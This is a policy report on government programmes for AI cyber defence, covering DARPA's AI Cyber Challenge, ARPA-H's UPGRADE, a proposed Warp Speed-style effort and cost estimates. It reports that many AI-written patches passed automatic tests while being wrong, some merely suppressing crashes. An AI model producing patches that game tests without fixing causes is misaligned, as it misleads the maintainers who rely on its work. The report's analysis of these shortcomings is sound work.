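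DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof or a verdict on a warning, so this is not the price of a repair, as some people assumed. The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. That figure overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because several teams often patched the same flaw. But it leaves out the two years of work spent building the systems and the time needed to check the patches.

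The patches need checking because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI tools and had experts read the patches that passed, of which 38 to 46 per cent were faulty. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. One patch to an image library made the edges of pictures the wrong colour. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong, so maintainers have to read every patch to find the bad ones.

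Much of the ranking depended on reliability. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, the security firm Trail of Bits. Three of the seven systems largely stopped scoring partway through. Two of them probably crashed because one program in the contest took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, and another system ran out of memory. A hospital that relied on such a system might not notice for days that it had stopped.

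### Who has used the systems since

All seven teams published their code. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast recorded soon after the final, one of the agency's directors said that people could just download the systems and start patching their software.

Half a year later, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had written them for the contest's cloud network, which the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 rented machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each team had also built its own way of starting jobs, passing files and limiting costs, so nobody could easily combine one team's flaw-finder with another's patch-writer.

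Chin and colleagues built a common framework that runs such systems on local machines and caps what each may spend on language models. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it, searched eight open-source projects and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, co-wrote the paper, so the result shows that the system's makers can get it working elsewhere but is little evidence that outsiders could. "Largely unusable" is also a little harsh on Trail of Bits, which released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

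DARPA and ARPA-H had foreseen some of this and set aside another $1.4 million, about 5 per cent of the original prize money, to encourage use. Each team can earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that payment depends on measurable adoption by infrastructure organisations, so the total paid out would be a simple gauge of success.

The contest is therefore good evidence against relying on such tools to spread without help. They were free, well publicised and legal for anyone to use, and their developers had no reason to withhold them. They still did not spread on their own, because a maintainer had to do a good deal of engineering before using one.

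### UPGRADE and the simulated hospital

ARPA-H has a separate programme for hospitals, called UPGRADE. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, it is investing more than $40 million in tools that automatically find and patch vulnerabilities in hospital systems. Equipment makers, security specialists and hospital IT staff work on it together. One team is building digital twins, which are simulations of a hospital's entire network.

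One of the main reasons hospitals patch slowly is that a patch might disrupt care, and a digital twin lets them test it first. If a supplier releases a patch for the laboratory's software, staff might wait a week for a quiet night to install it on the real network. On the twin, they can install it at noon, check whether test results still reach the emergency department, and undo it if they don't. They can also let an AI tool practise there and see how often it disconnects something it shouldn't.

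The simulated copy of a hospital is only useful if it includes the devices and software the hospital actually uses. Equifax's staff missed an old application because it wasn't on any of their lists, and a copy built from those lists would have left it out too. Jennifer Roberts, an office director at ARPA-H, said on DARPA's podcast that hospitals are a much harder problem because they have a variety of medical devices that all have to work around the clock. Hospitals also differ from one another, so a tool that behaves well in one simulated hospital may need more testing before it is safe in the next.

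Ee and Kraprayoon present UPGRADE as a model for similar programmes in water, ports and electricity, based on its design. They don't report how many flaws its tools have found or how many hospitals have installed them, and copying it would be hard to justify without those figures.

### An Operation Warp Speed for cyber defence

Ee and Kraprayoon's larger proposal, published in June 2026, is named after Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for the development, manufacture and delivery of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. They want the government to organise a similar effort for cyber defence while the best models remain restricted. It would have three tasks, which they call triage, translation and distribution.

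Triage means choosing whom to help first. The official US definition of "critical infrastructure" doesn't narrow the choice much, since it includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and would consider both the effects of losing each service and how long it takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. They would also prioritise products that many sectors depend on, such as open-source packages and the devices that connect an office network to the internet. According to the security firm Mandiant, the four flaws that attackers used most in 2024 were all in devices of that kind.

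Translation means turning a model into a tool that a utility can run. National laboratories would provide digital twins of control systems, AI companies would provide models and computing power, and operators would explain what goes wrong in practice. The government could pay for this work directly. It could also promise to buy any tool that meets a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop one for customers they now neglect.

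Distribution means getting the tool installed. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work temporarily on site with the operators, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers. They also mention an idea from Kamile Lukosiute of the research organisation GovAI for a national service that would train engineers and send them to organisations that can't afford to hire them.

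### One water utility

A hypothetical town of 9,000 people with three water operators would rank low on population alone. But its reserve tank holds only a day's water, it supplies the regional hospital, and several hundred other utilities use the same make of controller. Officials put it in the first group, partly because what they learn there will be useful elsewhere.

A national laboratory already has that controller in a simulated plant. Developers connect an AI tool, which detects that the controller accepts connections from the internet and blocks them all. This also cuts off the readings from a distant tank, which overflows. The developers change the tool so that it proposes a block and waits for an operator to approve it. They also reduce its alerts from 40 a day to three, because the town has no one to read that many.

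An engineer then spends two weeks at the real plant. On the first day she finds a modem that isn't on any diagram, because a pump supplier fitted it years ago without telling anyone. She removes it, replaces the default passwords and sets the remaining remote connection to require a second proof of identity. She also installs the tool and has the operators practise running the plant by hand.

A year later, one operator has retired and the pump supplier has fitted a new modem. If the programme was a single campaign, the town is nearly as vulnerable as it was before, unless the tool detects the modem and someone acts on the alert. A standing service with yearly visits would suit this town better than a rapid push like Warp Speed.

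The town also has less need for a strong model than one might expect. Developers might use one in the laboratory to look for flaws in the controller and test the tool. At the plant, the engineer provides most of the early protection, and she could do much of her work without AI.

### How well the vaccine comparison holds

The comparison is most convincing about delay. Ee and Kraprayoon point to China, which kept Covid-19 out for two years but had weaker vaccines and had persuaded too few old people to take them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. Restricting Mythos without improving hospitals' defences would waste the time gained in the same way.

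Going in order of priority, as with Covid vaccines, works less well for patches. Attackers can use a patch to work out an exploit, so releasing one puts people at risk until they install it, whereas vaccinating the old first did not make Covid more dangerous to the young. A programme that installed patches group by group would leave the last group exposed for longest. It therefore makes sense to prepare quietly and then update everyone as close to the same time as possible. Working in order of priority is better suited to tasks that reveal nothing to attackers, such as changing passwords and removing modems.

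A virus also mutates without a plan, while a criminal who finds one utility well defended can try another. Vaccinating people slows the spread of a disease to their neighbours, but securing a utility protects other utilities mainly against malicious code that spreads by itself, and might even lead human attackers to target them instead.

Nearly everyone could have the same vaccine, and trials had measured how well it worked, but plants differ from one another, as the overflowing tank illustrates, and there is no equivalent trial for the tools that would defend them. According to the National Academies, there are no widely accepted methods for evaluating what AI systems can do in attack or defence. Before promising to buy any tool above a certain standard, a government would have to work out how to test for it. The simulated plants could also be used for this testing.

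Cyber defence tools are easier to supply than vaccines. Factories needed months to make enough vaccine, but a finished tool costs almost nothing to copy. The expense is in adapting it to each site.

### Five gaps in the companies' programmes

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for IAPS, Kraprayoon also worked with Mittelsteadt to identify five gaps that Anthropic and OpenAI leave, some of which have since narrowed.

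| Gap | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access doesn't produce defence unless someone fits the model into real systems and routines | OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays experts to prepare repairs, but much of the companies' help is still credits |
| Developers know little about foreign threats, and reach few government agencies and infrastructure operators | Both programmes have admitted more of these organisations |
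| The programmes concentrate on finding flaws, while hospitals and utilities struggle to fix them | The number of reported open-source flaws without a known patch has grown |
| The best models cost too much for continuous use | Mythos has become about two-thirds cheaper |
| Thieves can target the developer, its contractors or any partner with access | Both companies require stronger logins from many users |

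The third gap is the most serious for a hospital, which can't install every patch and often doesn't need to. If attackers are using 12 of its 500 known flaws, it should deal with those 12 first. If one of them is in a scanner that can't be switched off, the hospital needs to know how to block the attack without a patch. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want national laboratories, AI developers and operators to build systems that give this advice. They also want the cybersecurity agency CISA to add such workarounds to its public list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

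On the fourth gap, they write that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, but they give no source and don't name the models. After Anthropic's price cuts, the ratio would now be about eight if the smaller models' prices had stayed the same. If a small model could watch a utility's network for $200 a month, Mythos would cost $5,000 a month at 25 times the price and $1,600 at eight times, which is still a lot for a town with three operators. The token price is only a rough guide to the total cost, since a better model may need fewer attempts.

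The comparison matters most for continuous work. Paying once for the best model to search a software library for vulnerabilities can make sense when millions of people use the library and share the benefit. Sorting a utility's security alerts is easier, but it has to be done every day, and the utility alone pays and benefits. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want the federal government to negotiate access to cheap models as well as the strongest ones, for its own agencies and for infrastructure operators.

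Their other recommendations start with the government. Agencies use a lot of custom software, which Glasswing's partners don't search and only the government can repair. CISA could look for suitable tools, including those from DARPA's contest. CISA and the NSA could also try AI systems that test federal networks by attacking them, and later offer the service to utilities.

### Two national assessments

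CSIS and the National Academies both published assessments for the United States in 2026. They agree on much, but only CSIS makes recommendations. The National Academies' statement of task ruled out recommendations, so their silence on how much to spend doesn't mean they oppose spending.

CSIS wants Congress to require companies and agencies to look for flaws and patch them, or at least give them strong incentives to do so. It also wants Congress to pay for this work in open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Under its proposal, the government would set minimum security standards for the software it buys, and apply them to its contractors after six months. CISA would design a better system for recording break-ins, and a new research centre would run it, so that defenders could recognise an attack that had already happened elsewhere.

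CSIS supports the June order's 30-day government review of new models, but would make it compulsory for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It also recommends that the government not keep any flaws found in these reviews for its own spying. That would deal with part of the NSA's conflict of interest.

CSIS suggests asking Glasswing's partner companies to help set the standards for federal software. These companies know the subject well, but they also sell software to the government and could favour requirements that their own products already meet. Google is one of the partners. Its charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the CSIS report, and Google staff were among those who commented on it.

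The National Academies put more weight on incentives and measurement. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected everything to the internet and thought about security later. Nadya Bliss, one of the National Academies authors, says in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) that security will keep getting less attention than new abilities unless incentives change. Her co-author Paul England thinks the main task is to shorten the time before defenders gain the advantage.

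CSIS wants organisations to strengthen their defences within months, but acknowledges that the best results for AI defence so far come from controlled tests and pilots. This fits the National Academies' complaint that nobody can measure these tools properly. A utility can close its remote connections now because the benefit is well understood, but it has less reason to rush to buy a tool that acts on its pumps automatically.

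### Cost, delay and who should pay

Ee and Kraprayoon don't estimate the cost of their programme. They argue that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a modest increase would cost far more than the programme. That comparison overstates the programme's benefit, because it would prevent only part of the damage.

A rough estimate for water utilities assumes that an engineer costs $150,000 a year, works 228 days and spends ten of them at each utility. Visiting all 152,000 public water systems once would then cost about $1 billion and take nearly 6,700 engineers a full year. Visiting only the 5,000 that matter most would cost about $33 million and take about 220 engineers. There are already too few security experts, so the first plan would be hard to staff at any price. The second would cost little more than DARPA's prizes, which is a strong practical argument for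 putting the most important systems first.

Governments also buy slowly. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years from announcement to final. AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than thirtyfold in two years, and a tool built around one model would be badly out of date on delivery. Officials can reduce this risk by specifying what a tool must achieve and letting the supplier change the model inside it, but this doesn't shorten the testing at a working plant.

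Public money might also pay for work that companies should do themselves. A company that sells controllers with a default password saves money if government engineers change it. Minimum standards for government purchases would shift some of the cost back to suppliers, as would limiting public help to companies that support their products for a fixed number of years. Ee and Kraprayoon would also ask banks and pension funds to contribute, because these institutions would lose heavily if widely used software failed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have already contributed, each giving $350,000 in model credits for the final of DARPA's contest, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

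The objection is weaker where there is nobody else to charge. Volunteers don't owe anyone free repairs, some manufacturers of old equipment have closed, and many water utilities are already public bodies.

### New weaknesses and help for attackers

Defensive tools can let attackers in. They often have wide access to a network, and the National Academies warn that hurried deployment may create flaws in the systems it is supposed to protect. Ee and Kraprayoon describe a recent case in which attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to steal credentials from people who installed it. Five of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest had built LiteLLM into their systems, and the framework that Chin and colleagues designed to spread those systems also relies on it. This does not mean that any of them installed the infected version, but a public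 programme that put the same tool in a thousand hospitals would give attackers one very valuable package to target.

A hospital can limit the risk by first using a tool only to read and report settings, which can do less harm than changing them, and then letting it do more as it proves reliable. This slows the programme down, which is a drawback for a plan meant to work quickly.

Criminals can also download whatever a government publishes. The contest's systems produce inputs that crash software, and a skilled attacker may be able to turn a crash into a break-in. DARPA accepted that risk when it made open release a condition of the prizes. Releasing the systems probably adds little danger now that open-weight models can write exploits themselves.

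The risk depends heavily on the tool. Tools that list the devices on a network, check their settings and test patches help the owner far more than an intruder, and Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to train models for such work. A system that breaks into networks automatically, like the ones Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to test, is much closer to Cobalt Strike, which criminals used against hospitals for years. A government would have good reason to restrict access to that kind of system even while paying for its use.

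### What governments have funded

The public commitments in the United States so far are mostly for developing tools.

| Programme | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | Prizes for building the systems |
| Further prizes for the finalists | Up to $1.4 million | Getting infrastructure organisations to use them |
| UPGRADE | More than $40 million | Hospital tools and simulated hospitals |
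| Executive Order 14409 | No new money | A clearinghouse for flaws, and easier access to tools for small organisations |

The three funded programmes total about $71 million. That excludes ordinary cybersecurity budgets, state programmes such as Minnesota's and other countries' spending. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for defenders, about 14 times as much, although most of that is probably credit for its own models. Of the $71 million, only the $1.4 million in further prizes, about 2 per cent, is specifically for getting finished tools into use.
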